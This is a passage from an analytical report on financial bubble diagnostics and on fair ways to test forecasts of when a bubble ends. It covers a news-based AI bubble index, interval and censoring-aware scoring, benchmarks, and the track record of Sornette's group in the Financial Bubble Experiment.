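The study also found that the press warns of crashes far too often. On average, its coverage implied a 20% chance of a major crash in the next six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, according to the Sputnik report. The researchers call this "crying wolf", so they look at whether journalists are more worried than usual, which they say is the useful signal. In the same report, a crash followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%, but such episodes are rare, and the researchers knew how each had ended when they built the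 index.

Hindsight could inflate the index's record in two other ways. The 22 bubbles are booms that people later agreed to call bubbles, and these tend to be the ones that collapsed. The language model was probably also trained on accounts of those collapses, so it may find more signs of a bubble in an article from 1999 than a reader would have found at the time. Neither problem affects the reading for September 2026, whose outcome was unknown.

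The articles run from 1843 to 2013, and the researchers then extended the index to 2026. The reliability of the September reading therefore depends on how well the relationship between news and bubbles holds 13 years after the archive ends.

The index may also help predict returns. Techkoll reports that high readings have tended to come before lower Nasdaq returns over the next 12 to 24 months. 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports that using the index cut the error in forecasts of the next 12 months' return by 11%. This gain is modest, and the dot-com years probably account for much of it, since the Nasdaq only dates from 1971.

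Marco Grotteria, one of the researchers, also co-wrote an article on the business school's website titled *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026). The title goes well beyond the study's findings. The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* that none of the probabilities is the chance of an imminent crash. The researchers say that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst.

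### How far an alarm should change the odds

Whatever the diagnostic, what an alarm is worth depends on two rates. *Power* is the chance that the alarm sounds when there is a bubble, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it sounds when there isn't one. Bayes' rule combines them with the odds that the forecaster gave before the alarm:

$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

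In Chen and colleagues' simulated technology booms, the PSY test signaled a bubble 93% of the time when there was none. If an alarm with that false alarm rate also sounded in every bubble, hearing it would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a bubble from 50% to only about 52%. In 200 markets, 100 with a bubble and 100 without, it would sound in all 100 bubbles and in 93 of the other markets, so 100 of the 193 alarms would be right.

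Among 100 bubbles and 100 other markets, an alarm that detects only 60% of bubbles but has a 5% false alarm rate would sound in 60 bubbles and five other markets. The chance of a bubble given an alarm therefore rises to 60 in 65, or about 92%. This alarm misses 40 bubbles, but it is far more informative when it sounds.

If an alarm always sounds in a bubble, its silence rules one out, but with a 93% false alarm rate it would stay silent in only seven of the 100 markets without a bubble. If the alarm with 60% power stays silent, the chance of a bubble falls from 50% to about 30%.

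The same arithmetic gives a rough interpretation of the 74% figure for *The Economist* index. If the index follows a bell curve in both bubble and normal months, with the same spread in each, an alarm set to sound in 5% of normal months would sound in about 23% of bubble months.

| Power | False alarm rate | Chance of a bubble after an alarm, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
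| 100% | 93% | 52% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 92% | 57% |
| 23% | 5% | 82% | 34% |

The starting chance matters a lot. A forecaster who thinks bubbles are rare, and starts from 10%, should still be unsure after an alarm with 60% power and a 5% false alarm rate. To raise the chance to 97%, the evidence has to be about 32 times as likely in a bubble as without one if the forecaster starts from 50%, and about 290 times as likely if the forecaster starts from 10%.

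Several alarms together can provide evidence that strong, but only if they are independent. One alarm with 60% power and a 5% false alarm rate would raise a 50% chance of a crash to 92%. A second, independent alarm with the same rates would raise it to more than 99%, but one that only repeats the first would leave it at 92%. Most signs of an AI bubble are closer to repeats. A fast rise in share prices makes shares look expensive, encourages companies to issue more of them, and gives journalists a reason to write about bubbles, so Lamont's 70% and the index's 97% partly reflect the same price rise.

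## How to test a termination window

A termination window is easier to check than a diagnosis of a bubble, because everyone will eventually know what the price did between the two dates. But forecasters can make almost any set of windows look good if they decide afterwards what counts as an end or which of their forecasts to count. A fair test therefore consists mostly of choices that they write down before the first forecast.

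For example, a forecaster issues a forecast for one share index on day 0, gives a window from trading day 20 to trading day 80, and follows the index until day 250, about a year later.

### Defining the end

A workable definition of a bubble's end needs a minimum fall and a time limit. For example, the bubble ends on the first day when the index closes at a one-year high and then, without setting a new high, closes at least 20% lower within 60 trading days. A forecast is correct if its window contains the day of that high. Nobody can recognise that day as it happens, so if the window closes on day 80, the forecaster may have to wait until day 140 before calling the forecast a miss.

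The forecaster could instead use the day the fall reaches 20%. Everyone would know that date at once, but it can come weeks after the peak. The peak matches the LPPLS model better, because the model's critical time is the date by which growth has to stop.

The size of the fall can be a fixed percentage or depend on the asset's volatility. Typical moves grow with the square root of time, so an index that typically moves 16% in a year moves about 8% in 60 trading days ($16\% \times \sqrt{60/252}$), and a share that typically moves 50% in a year moves about 24%. A 20% fall in 60 days is therefore rare for the index but routine for the share. A fixed percentage is closer to what investors care about. But if a forecaster covers many assets, a fixed percentage rewards picking the volatile ones, so a multiple of each asset's typical move seems fairer.

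*Detection of Crashes and Rebounds in Major Equity Markets* (Yan, Rebib and colleagues, 2011) sets no minimum size for a crash. It defines a crash as beginning on any day whose price is the highest within 100 days on either side. This avoids arguments about a threshold, but such days are common even in random prices. A random walk has a chance of about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$ of staying below today's price for the next $n$ trading days, and the same chance of having been below it for the previous $n$. A hundred calendar days contain about 69 trading days, so about one trading day in 217 ($\pi \times 69$) would qualify, or slightly more than one a year.

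Without a definition of a crash, researchers end up with cases they can't classify. In *Predictability of large future changes in major financial indices*, Sornette and Zhou built an alarm index from LPPLS fits and called defining a crash a "delicate and still only partly resolved task". They counted 15 alarms for Hong Kong's Hang Seng index: six successes, six false alarms and three that were neither. The alarms were right 60% of the time if the three count as successes, and 40% if they don't. Two of the six successes were crashes they had used to train the method. Without those two, the 40% falls to 31% (4 of 13).

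Choosing among several outcomes causes the same problem. Wang and Chen propose a test for AI shares that estimates the probability of a drawdown above some size within some horizon, controlling for features such as momentum and volatility. They don't specify the size or the horizon, and they say the outcome could also be a fall in valuations or a cut in earnings forecasts. If a useless diagnostic has a 5% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one. A forecaster can study all three outcomes but has to say in advance which one counts.

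A levelling-off, which the Zurich group accepts as an end, also needs a numerical definition, such as an index no higher 120 trading days after the peak than at the peak. A random walk without an upward trend would be lower 120 trading days after any given day about half the time, so it makes sense to report plateaus separately from falls, with their own benchmark.

### Sealing the forecast

A digital fingerprint published in advance, like the Zurich group's, can prove that a forecast came before the outcome. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the forecast file. Once the file is released, anyone can run it through the same program and check that the strings match.

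Sornette and colleagues first used a hash function called MD5, and four days later added strings from the stronger SHA-2 family because of concern about MD5's weaknesses. With a weak function, a dishonest forecaster could prepare two files with the same string, one forecasting a crash in June and the other in September, and release whichever came true. If a file contains only the name of an index and two dates, a reader could discover the forecast by trying every combination until one produced the right string. Adding a long random phrase to the file prevents this.

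Someone other than the forecaster must record when the forecast was made. The Zurich group uploaded its strings to a public archive of scientific papers, which dates each version and keeps the old ones. A date on the forecaster's own website would be less convincing, since the forecaster can change it.

The group sealed its forecasts to avoid problems of liability, ethics and speculation. Sealing also stops a forecast from moving the price it concerns. However, nobody can act on a sealed warning, and outsiders can't object to a vague definition until it is too late to fix. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the definition of the end and the closing date, and to seal only the assets and their windows.

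A hash does not stop a forecaster from sealing many files and opening only those that turned out right. If each window has a 21% chance of being right by luck, a forecaster who seals five windows for unrelated assets has a $1 - 0.79^5$, or about 70%, chance of getting at least one right. The forecaster therefore has to number the files and open all of them on a date fixed in advance. Even this can't rule out a second set of forecasts under another name, so readers still have to trust the forecaster a little.

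### Allowing for no end at all

A window's percentage may be conditional on the bubble ending within the horizon, as it was in the Zurich group's method. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 50% chance that the bubble won't end by then, a 60% window has only a 30% chance of containing the end. If the definition of an end requires a fall, even the LPPLS model allows for the bubble not ending, because a crash is never certain in that model.

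A complete forecast divides 100% probability among all possible outcomes. In the example, the forecaster might give a 10% chance of an end before day 20, 45% between day 20 and day 80, 15% between day 80 and day 250, and 30% for no end by day 250. Published windows tend to leave out the last number. Without it, the forecaster can always say that the end is late if the bubble is still growing.

### Recording the assets without a warning

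Suppose that 100 assets have recently had large run-ups. A forecaster flags 25 of the run-ups as about to end, and 15 of those end within six months. Whether this 60% success rate shows skill depends on how many of the other 75 run-ups also end within six months.

| | Ended within six months | Did not end |
|---|---|---|
| 25 flagged assets | 15 | 10 |
| 75 unflagged assets, market A | 45 | 30 |
| 75 unflagged assets, market B | 15 | 60 |

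In market A, 60% of the unflagged assets ended, the same share as among the flagged ones, so the forecaster did no better than picking at random. The forecaster flagged 25% of the assets that ended (15 of 60) and 25% of those that didn't (10 of 40). In market B, 20% of the unflagged assets ended, so the forecaster did much better than random picking. The forecaster flagged half of the assets that ended (15 of 30) and 14% of those that didn't (10 of 70).

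The phrase "false alarm rate" can hide this difference. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) uses it for the share of alarms that fail. That share is 40% (10 of 25) in both markets. A and B differ in the share of assets without an end that the forecaster flagged, and calculating that share requires data on the unflagged assets.

The comparison group could be every asset that the forecaster scanned, or only those with similar run-ups. The whole list is easier to define, but a diagnostic can then score well just by flagging assets whose prices have risen a lot. Matching on the run-up prevents this, and the screen that Greenwood and colleagues used is a ready-made rule for it. Each unflagged asset should get the same calendar window as a flagged one. The comparison list has to go into the sealed file too, or the forecaster could pick a flattering one later.

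A close fit to the model can't replace this comparison. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, the LPPLS formula explained at least 99.6% of the variation in smooth curves that had no log-periodic pattern. When the pattern was real, the same formula estimated the critical time to within about six steps from 400 steps ahead. The study credits a detector with an early warning only if its false alarm rate is also low, and tests the LPPLS detector alongside simpler ones, such as one based on rising variance.

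### Choosing a benchmark

A window has some chance of containing an end by luck. The simplest way to estimate this chance is to count how often qualifying falls have begun in the past, and assume that they begin at random at that rate. If $\lambda$ is the number of falls per year and $w$ the length of the window in trading days, then

$$P(\text{at least one fall begins in the window}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda w/252}$$

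The exponent is the expected number of falls during the window, and $e$ raised to minus that number is the chance of no falls. A year has about 252 trading days, so at a rate of two falls a year, the expected number in a window of 60 trading days is $2 \times 60/252 = 0.476$. The chance of no falls is $e^{-0.476}$, or 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of at least one.

| Qualifying falls per year | 20-day window | 60-day window | 120-day window |
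|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| One | 8% | 21% | 38% |
| Two | 15% | 38% | 61% |

The definition of the end has to come first because a small threshold raises the number of falls and makes hits easy. If falls came once a year, a forecaster would have a 0.8% chance of getting at least six hits in ten 60-day windows by luck. If they came twice a year, the chance would be about 13%. These figures add up the binomial probabilities of six to ten hits, a test that Zechar and Jordan (2008) recommend in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* for a single set of earthquake alarms.

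The 38% is the chance that *any* qualifying fall begins in the window. If only the first fall after day 0 counts as the end, the chance is lower, because that fall may come before the window opens. For the window from day 20 to day 80, the chance is 32%.

*More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* applies this reasoning to a scan of the Hang Seng index from 1980 to 1999. Sornette and Johansen had found nine log-periodic spells, and a drawdown of at least 5% followed eight of them. But by their own count, the index had at least eight drawdowns of 10% or more in that period, about one every two and a half years, and 5% falls are more common. Requiring a good fit may also have selected periods without a crash, since a large fall in the middle of a window would spoil the fit. The next crash would then usually come fairly soon, even if the formula had no predictive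 power.

Earthquake scientists have found that a purely random benchmark can be too easy to beat. Luen and Stark tested a naive rule: after every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predict another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The rule correctly predicted 85 earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, not counting any that followed a larger one nearby. When they shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times, it never got more than 48 right. The rule's success was highly significant by the usual standard, but it worked only because earthquakes cluster, and shuffling the dates destroys the clusters.

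Large falls in share prices cluster too, because turbulent months tend to follow one another. Luen and Stark suggest leaving the events as they happened and comparing the forecaster's success with that of a naive rule. For example, a weather forecaster has little to offer unless they can beat the rule that tomorrow will be like today. The equivalent rule for markets would be to open a 60-day window after every fall of 10%.

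For AI shares, I don't expect any single benchmark to be enough, so a good test should include at least two. These are the past frequency of falls after similar run-ups in assets with similar volatility, and the naive clustering rule. Simple benchmarks can be hard to beat. Zechar and Jordan compared two elaborate forecasts of Californian earthquakes with a map that smoothed the locations of past ones, and neither forecast did significantly better.

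### Scoring width and coverage together

A forecaster can achieve any hit rate by making the windows wide enough. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, gives the extreme case: an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is always right. The *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, charges for width as well as for misses. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives it in a form where lower is better:

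$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{days by which the window missed})$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the first and last days of the window, and $\alpha$ is the chance the forecaster assigns to a miss. For a 90% window, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each day of a miss adds $2/0.1 = 20$ points. A 90% window that is 60 days wide and misses by 14 days scores $60 + 20 \times 14 = 340$. A 250-day window that contains the end scores 250, which is better. If the forecaster had called the narrow window a 60% window, each day would have added only 5 points, for a score of 130.

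Because of the penalty, forecasters score best on average by giving the window they actually believe. Suppose the best possible forecast of an end date is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 days. The forecaster must give a 90% window but can choose its width.

| Width of the "90%" window | How often it contains the end | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 68% | 160 |
| 99 days | 90% | 124 |
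| 150 days | 99% | 152 |
| 250 days | Almost always | 250 |

The window that contains the end 90% of the time gets the best average score. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure dates of 10,000 products and compared several invented forecasters. One knew the true odds, and another had the same information but expected failures too soon. The first ranked higher under two proper scores, but the second ranked higher under an improper one, which simply rewards giving a high probability to what happened.

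*Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) estimates a range for the critical time instead of a single date. The estimate relies on the LPPLS model being right, but the interval score can test the range without that assumption because it compares the range with the actual peak.

Forecasts can also be scored by trading profit, which investors care about, but profit depends on the direction of the market as well as the quality of the forecasts. Yan and colleagues traded on their alarms in ten stock markets from 1999 to about 2010 and, after adjusting for risk, beat buying and holding in seven. Treasury bills also earned more than shares in seven of the ten markets over the period, so an investor who ignored the alarms and held only bills would have beaten the shares just as often.

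### The error diagram

The interval score applies to one window at a time. To evaluate a whole series of alarms, earthquake scientists use the *error diagram*, or Molchan diagram, which plots the fraction of events missed (vertical axis) against the fraction of time the alarms cover (horizontal axis). A forecaster who never sounds an alarm is at the top left, with no time covered and every event missed, and one who always sounds it is at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these two points, and a good forecaster's alarms fall below it, near the bottom left corner.

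Suppose an index has eight qualifying falls in 1,000 trading days, and five separate 60-day windows catch four of them. The windows cover 30% of the time and miss 50% of the falls, while random windows would miss 70% on average. The chance of catching four or more of the eight by luck is 19%, so this result is only weak evidence of skill.

Most diagnostics produce a number, so the forecaster has to choose how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Yan and colleagues avoided this choice by trying every level. They trained their method on prices of Japan's Nikkei index up to April 1999 and tested it on the next 4,141 days, which included seven crashes by their count. Each alarm lasted 41 days. They started with the highest value of their alarm index and lowered the trigger until the alarms had caught one crash, then two, and so on, plotting a point each time. Their points were below the random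 line, but there were only seven points, and Luen and Stark warn that this line is an easy benchmark.

Zechar and Jordan reduce such a curve to one number, the *area skill score*, which is the area above the curve. It is 1 for perfect alarms and averages ½ for random ones. Changing the horizontal axis can also make the diagram stricter. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a version that weights each region by its past rate of earthquakes, so that an alarm in an active region is penalized more than one in a quiet region. A market version could penalize alarms more in turbulent months.

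Sornette and Zhou summarise their alarms by the *prediction gain*, the fraction of events caught divided by the fraction of time covered. They report large gains when the alarms cover little time. *ANADEF* (2026), a study of earthquake alarms, warns that this ratio can become very large in small samples because it divides by a tiny number. If alarms cover 1% of the time and catch one event in ten, the gain is 10, from a single success. The study recommends subtracting the two fractions instead, which gives 9 percentage points here, and reporting an exact confidence interval for the hit rate. For six hits in ten, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%.

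### Bubbles that are still running

Some bubbles will still be running when the test closes. Statisticians call these cases *censored*, because nobody knows when they will end, if they end at all. The two obvious ways of handling them are both wrong. Suppose a forecaster flags ten bubbles, and days are counted from each flag. Two end within 100 days. Four were flagged late and are still running on day 100, when the test closes. The test follows the other four until day 200, and two of those end between days 100 and 200.

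Dropping the four censored bubbles leaves six, of which four ended, or 67%. This is too high because it discards bubbles that had survived for 100 days. Counting the censored bubbles as if they had lasted to day 200 gives four ends among ten bubbles, or 40%, which is too low. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each bubble for as long as the test followed it. Eight of ten survived the first 100 days, and two of the four still being followed survived the next 100, so the chance of surviving all 200 days is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The estimated chance of an end within 200 days is therefore 60%.

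Forecasts for censored bubbles can also be scored fairly. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that the forecast should lose the same information as the outcome. If we know only that the bubble lasted beyond day 80, the score should depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to it lasting that long. The logarithmic score is then minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and lower is again better. The table compares the complete forecast from the example with a benchmark of two random falls a year.

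| Outcome | Forecaster's probability | Forecaster's score | Benchmark's probability | Benchmark's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End before day 20 | 10% | 2.30 | 15% | 1.92 |
| End from day 20 to day 80 | 45% | 0.80 | 32% | 1.13 |
| End from day 80 to day 250 | 15% | 1.90 | 39% | 0.94 |
| No end by day 250 | 30% | 1.20 | 14% | 1.98 |

If the test had to close on day 80 with the bubble still running, the forecaster would score 0.80, having put 45% on the last two rows together, and the benchmark would score 0.63, having put 53% on them. The benchmark would rightly be slightly ahead, because the window had closed without the bubble ending.

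Taggart and colleagues show that the interval score also stays fair if the test treats every date beyond the horizon as the horizon itself. Suppose that the forecaster had given a 90% window from day 20 to day 80, and no end came by the horizon at day 250. The score would be at least $60 + 20 \times 170 = 3{,}460$, while a window from day 20 to day 250 would score 230. A forecaster who thought there was a 30% chance of no end by day 250 could not honestly close a 90% window before then, because such a window leaves only a 5% chance of a later end. Taggart and colleagues also prove that no comparable score exists for an *average* end date, so forecasters who expect censoring should give a median or a window instead.

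All these methods assume that the test's closing date has nothing to do with when the bubble ends. Forecasters break this assumption if they stop following an asset because their forecast looks wrong, or extend the test until a crash happens. Fixing the closing date in advance solves most of the problem, though a takeover can still remove a company from the market early.

### Counting independent cases

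How many windows would it take to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a benchmark that is right 35% of the time? The test needs a pass mark somewhere between the two rates. It should be high enough that the benchmark passes by luck only 5% of the time, and low enough that the skilled forecaster passes 80% of the time. The number of windows is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

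where $p_0$ is 0.35 and $p_1$ is 0.60. Each square root measures how much the outcome of one window varies. The 1.645 is how many standard deviations above average a result has to be for luck to reach it only 5% of the time, and the 0.842 does the same job for the skilled forecaster's 20% chance of failing. The top of the fraction is $1.645 \times 0.477 + 0.842 \times 0.490 = 1.197$. Dividing by 0.25 gives 4.79, and squaring that gives 22.9, or about 23 windows.

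The formula is approximate because hits come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives 26 windows with a pass mark of 14 hits. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more windows, about 145 to tell a 45% hit rate from 35%.

These have to be independent windows, and share prices tend to fall together. If $n$ windows have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, they are worth only

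$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When $\rho$ is 0, this is $n$, and when $\rho$ is 1, it is 1, because every window then gives the same answer. For 25 assets with a correlation of 0.5, it is $25/(1 + 24 \times 0.5) = 25/13$, or 1.9. Reaching 23 would take 12 rounds of 25 forecasts each. At two rounds a year, the test would last six years.

Adding more assets with the same correlation hardly helps, because a hundred of them are equivalent to only 1.98 independent windows, and no number is equivalent to more than two. Lower correlation helps a lot. Twenty-five assets with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 7.4 windows, so four rounds would be enough. A forecaster who wants results sooner should therefore look for bubbles in unrelated markets, such as a farm commodity, a currency and a property market, rather than in more technology shares. More frequent rounds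 are less useful than they seem, because forecasts made a month apart mostly concern the same bubbles.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it may not be too high. About 20 of the 25 assets for which the Zurich group sealed windows in November 2010 had a major correction within three days of the same date. If the correlation were 0.7 for the Magnificent Seven, which all depend partly on AI, their seven windows would be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones.

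## How forecasts published in advance have fared

Didier Sornette's group in Zurich has the longest record of dated bubble forecasts. It published its early forecasts openly, sealed three batches between 2009 and 2011 for the Financial Bubble Experiment, and has since posted its diagnoses on its Financial Crisis Observatory website.

### Open forecasts before the experiment

*Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) lists the forecasts that the group counts as successes. The most convincing is Zhou and Sornette's forecast, published by February 2006, that the US housing boom would end around the middle of that year. National house prices did peak then, and fell by more than a quarter over the next six years.

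The list also includes a forecast that the British housing boom would end in mid-2004. Price growth slowed after that, but prices did not peak until 2007, when they were about a fifth higher than in mid-2004.

Jiang and colleagues admit one failure. In 2002, Sornette and Zhou forecast that US shares would keep falling along a log-periodic path, but the market recovered in 2003. Jiang and colleagues argue that this failure should be recorded separately, because forecasting how long a slump will last is different from forecasting when a bubble will end. They liken the difference to that between predicting a death and predicting a birth. The distinction is reasonable, but they drew it in reply to critics who had pointed to the failure.

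#### Oil in 2008

In *The 2006-2008 Oil Bubble and Beyond*, published in June 2008, Sornette, Woodard and Zhou diagnosed an oil bubble from prices up to 27 May. They wrote that it was close to a local peak and might already have reached it, but they couldn't rule out a larger bubble that would continue for years. Oil peaked at $145.29 a barrel on 3 July and fell to $40.81 by 5 December, according to *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009). This 72% fall began five weeks after their data ended, which strongly supports the warning.

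The group also says that it predicted a peak between 17 May and 14 July, with 80% confidence. However, *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) presents this window as the main result of a "post-crash analysis". The group calculated the window from prices available in May, but did so after it knew when oil had peaked. The window was therefore a back-test, unlike the warning, which was an advance forecast.

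Another group's paper, *World Financial 2014-2016 Market Bubbles* (2016), claims an even more precise success with a forecast, made three months ahead, that the oil bubble would burst in early July 2008. The same forecast put the end of oil's longer rise in the second half of 2010. The paper counts this as correct too, although it dates the start of the real decline to mid-2014.

#### Chinese shares in 2007 and 2009

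Zhou and Sornette diagnosed a bubble in Chinese shares in early September 2007 and expected it to end in early 2008. Sornette announced this on 18 October at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm. The fund managers replied that the Chinese government would not allow a crash before the Beijing Olympics in August 2008.

The Shanghai Composite index had already peaked on 16 October, two days before the announcement. It then lost more than 70% in a year. The diagnosis of a bubble was useful, but the predicted date was wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong peaked later, on 2 November, but that was still two months before the predicted date. The group had not published the forecast in writing.

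The 2009 forecast is much better documented. On 10 July, Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009) publicly predicted in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* that the Shanghai index would reach its critical time between 17 and 27 July, a 60% window. They based this on ten LPPLS fits that started on different dates and all ended on 9 July. The ten estimates ranged from 10 July to 10 August.

The index peaked on 4 August, eight days after the 60% window closed but inside the wider range. It fell 22% in August, the largest fall among the 89 indexes Bloomberg tracked, and did not regain its peak until 2015. If falls of this size began twice a year, a random 31-day window would contain the start of one about 16% of the time. This forecast is probably the group's best published window for a share market.

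The group's later accounts make the forecast look a little better than it was. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the full range of the ten estimates as an 80% window. The ten fits used mostly the same prices, so they are far from independent. The label would be about right for ten independent draws from the right distribution, whose range would contain the true date 82% of the time ($9/11$). Jiang and colleagues also say that a new analysis on 14 July "tightened up" the 80% window to 19 July to 3 August. The group did not publish that window at the time, and it missed the peak by a day.

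### Volume I: four assets

One objection to this record is that people remember and repeat the successful forecasts. In the Financial Bubble Experiment, Sornette's group addressed this by promising to reveal every sealed forecast, right or wrong.

The first volume covered Brazilian shares (the Ibovespa index), an index of euro-denominated corporate bonds, gold and cotton. The group sealed the first three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and the cotton forecast on 23 December, and Sornette and colleagues published the results in May 2010.

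| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What happened by late April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct – 29 Nov | 19 Oct – 17 Dec | An 11% fall began about two weeks after the 90% window closed |
| Euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct – 16 Jan | 11 Oct – 9 Feb | Growth had slowed before the forecast, and the largest fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 Nov – 25 Feb | 13 Oct – 7 Sept | A 13% fall began inside the 60% window |
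| Cotton | 31 Dec – 16 Mar | 5 Dec – 9 Apr | A 12% fall began inside the 60% window, and the price then rebounded |

The group concluded that the results for Brazilian shares and gold supported both the hypothesis that bubbles can be diagnosed in real time (H1) and the hypothesis that forecasts can bracket their end (H2). It said the bond bubble was real but had ended one or two months before the forecast, and it called cotton a partial success or failure.

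#### Brazilian shares and bonds

The Brazilian forecast counts as a success only because the group treats a levelling-off as the end of a bubble. The group cited falls in the share of days on which the index rose and in a smoothed growth rate as evidence that growth had slowed within the forecast window.

Both signs are weak evidence. The group selects assets that have been rising unusually fast, so their growth will probably slow afterwards even if prices are random. The smoothed growth rate also averages prices over 120 or 180 days, centred on each date, so it can't show that growth slowed within a 60-day window. The 11% fall only took the index back to roughly where it had been on the day of the forecast.

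The bond forecast had the weakest signal from the start. Only 11 of the 619 sub-periods the group tested showed the LPPLS pattern, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazilian shares and 118 of 417 for gold. The group later developed a bubble index and said it would have led them to leave the bonds out. That is a sensible lesson, but it does not count as a forecast because they drew it in hindsight.

#### Gold and cotton

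The 90% window for gold lasted almost eleven months, which contradicts the group's published method of using only fits with a critical time within six months of the latest price. The gold data ended on 27 October 2009, so that method could not have produced a window extending beyond late April 2010. The group must have handled gold differently, but it did not explain how.

The gold price had also passed its December 2009 peak by mid-May 2010. On 12 May, the group named gold in Swiss francs as a bubble again. The dollar price kept climbing until September 2011, when it was about 55% above the December 2009 peak, so the supposed end of the bubble was a pause in a longer rise.

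Cotton is a similar case, and it appears in all three volumes. In May 2010 the group suggested that it had found a "baby" bubble inside a larger one. It was right that cotton would rise further: the price went from about 75 cents a pound in December 2009 to more than $2 in March 2011, then fell by about half within months. The first forecast window for cotton coincided with a dip more than a year before the real collapse.

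#### Scoring the four windows

Here, a bubble ends at the start of the largest fall after the forecast, provided that the fall is at least 10%. The interval score for a 90% window is its width in days plus 20 points for each day by which it misses. The benchmark is a window from the forecast date to 1 May 2010, when the results were due.

| Asset | Group's 90% window | Benchmark window |
|---|---|---|
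| Brazilian shares | 59 + 20 × 14 = 339 | 180 |
| Gold | 329 | 180 |
| Cotton | 125 | 129 |

Lower scores are better, so the group did much worse than the benchmark on two assets and about the same on the third. The bonds did not fall by 10%, so scoring them this way would penalize the group heavily. If the bubble ended in September, as the group believed, both windows missed it, but the group's was closer.

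Falls of this size are very common, so the benchmark does not rely on knowing that all three prices would fall. A price that follows a random walk without a trend, and typically moves by 25% in a year, has about a 90% chance of falling at least 10% from some peak within six months. For a price that typically moves by 20% in a year, the chance is about 80%.

The group deliberately chose modest bubbles, arguing that great crashes come only once or twice a decade, so a test limited to them would take longer than an academic career. That is true, but a forecaster who counts small falls has to show that they came more often inside the forecast window than they usually do, and the group did not make this comparison.

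### Volume II: the Nasdaq in 2010

The second volume used data up to 12 May 2010, and the group posted its digital fingerprint on 31 May. The volume named seven assets as bubbles: cotton, gold, oil, palladium and platinum, all priced in Swiss francs, plus the Nasdaq Composite index and an index of US property shares. It gave a window for when the bubble would end only for palladium, platinum and the two indexes.

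Sornette and colleagues published the assets and windows in November 2010 and posted their analysis of the results separately on the Observatory's website. Readers can check the Nasdaq forecast using prices alone. Its 90% window opened on 28 May, and its 60% window ran from 5 July to 12 August.

The Nasdaq had already peaked on 23 April, at about 2,530, and was at about 2,425 when the data ended. It then fell a further 14% to 2,092, its lowest close of the year, on 2 July, the last trading day before the 60% window opened. The index ended that window higher than it began, and by early November it had passed its April peak.

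The forecast therefore missed the peak by more than a month. An investor who waited for the 60% window to sell would have sold close to the bottom. Palladium and platinum also dropped sharply in the week of 17 May, before either of their 60% windows opened.

The Nasdaq is also a difficult case for H1. In early December 2026 the index stood at about ten times its level when the group called it a bubble, and it had not since closed below its July 2010 low. This does not prove that the price was fair in 2010, because nobody could have foreseen all the profits technology companies went on to earn. But if the index was overpriced, the overpricing corrected itself over time.

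### Volume III: 25 windows and one shared fall

The third volume was much larger, listing 27 assets that the group considered bubbles, with windows for 25 of them. The group sealed the list on 12 November 2010 and opened it on 2 May 2011. It gave each forecast a score of 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), which Sornette and colleagues themselves call "somewhat subjective".

| | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 | No score |
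|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: was it a bubble? (27 assets) | 24 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| H2: did it end in the window? (25 assets) | 15 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Copper and sugar were the two assets without an H2 score. Of the other 23 windows, 15 (65%) were successes. If each window had a 35% chance of being right by luck and the windows were independent, the chance of 15 or more successes would be about 0.3%.

But the windows were far from independent. The group marked 20 of the 25 assets as having had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. Share indexes in London, Hong Kong, Mumbai and New York fell at about the same time as corn, cotton and the Australian dollar. One event can explain nearly all the successes:

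| H2 score | 20 assets in the shared fall | 5 other assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| No score | 2 | 0 |

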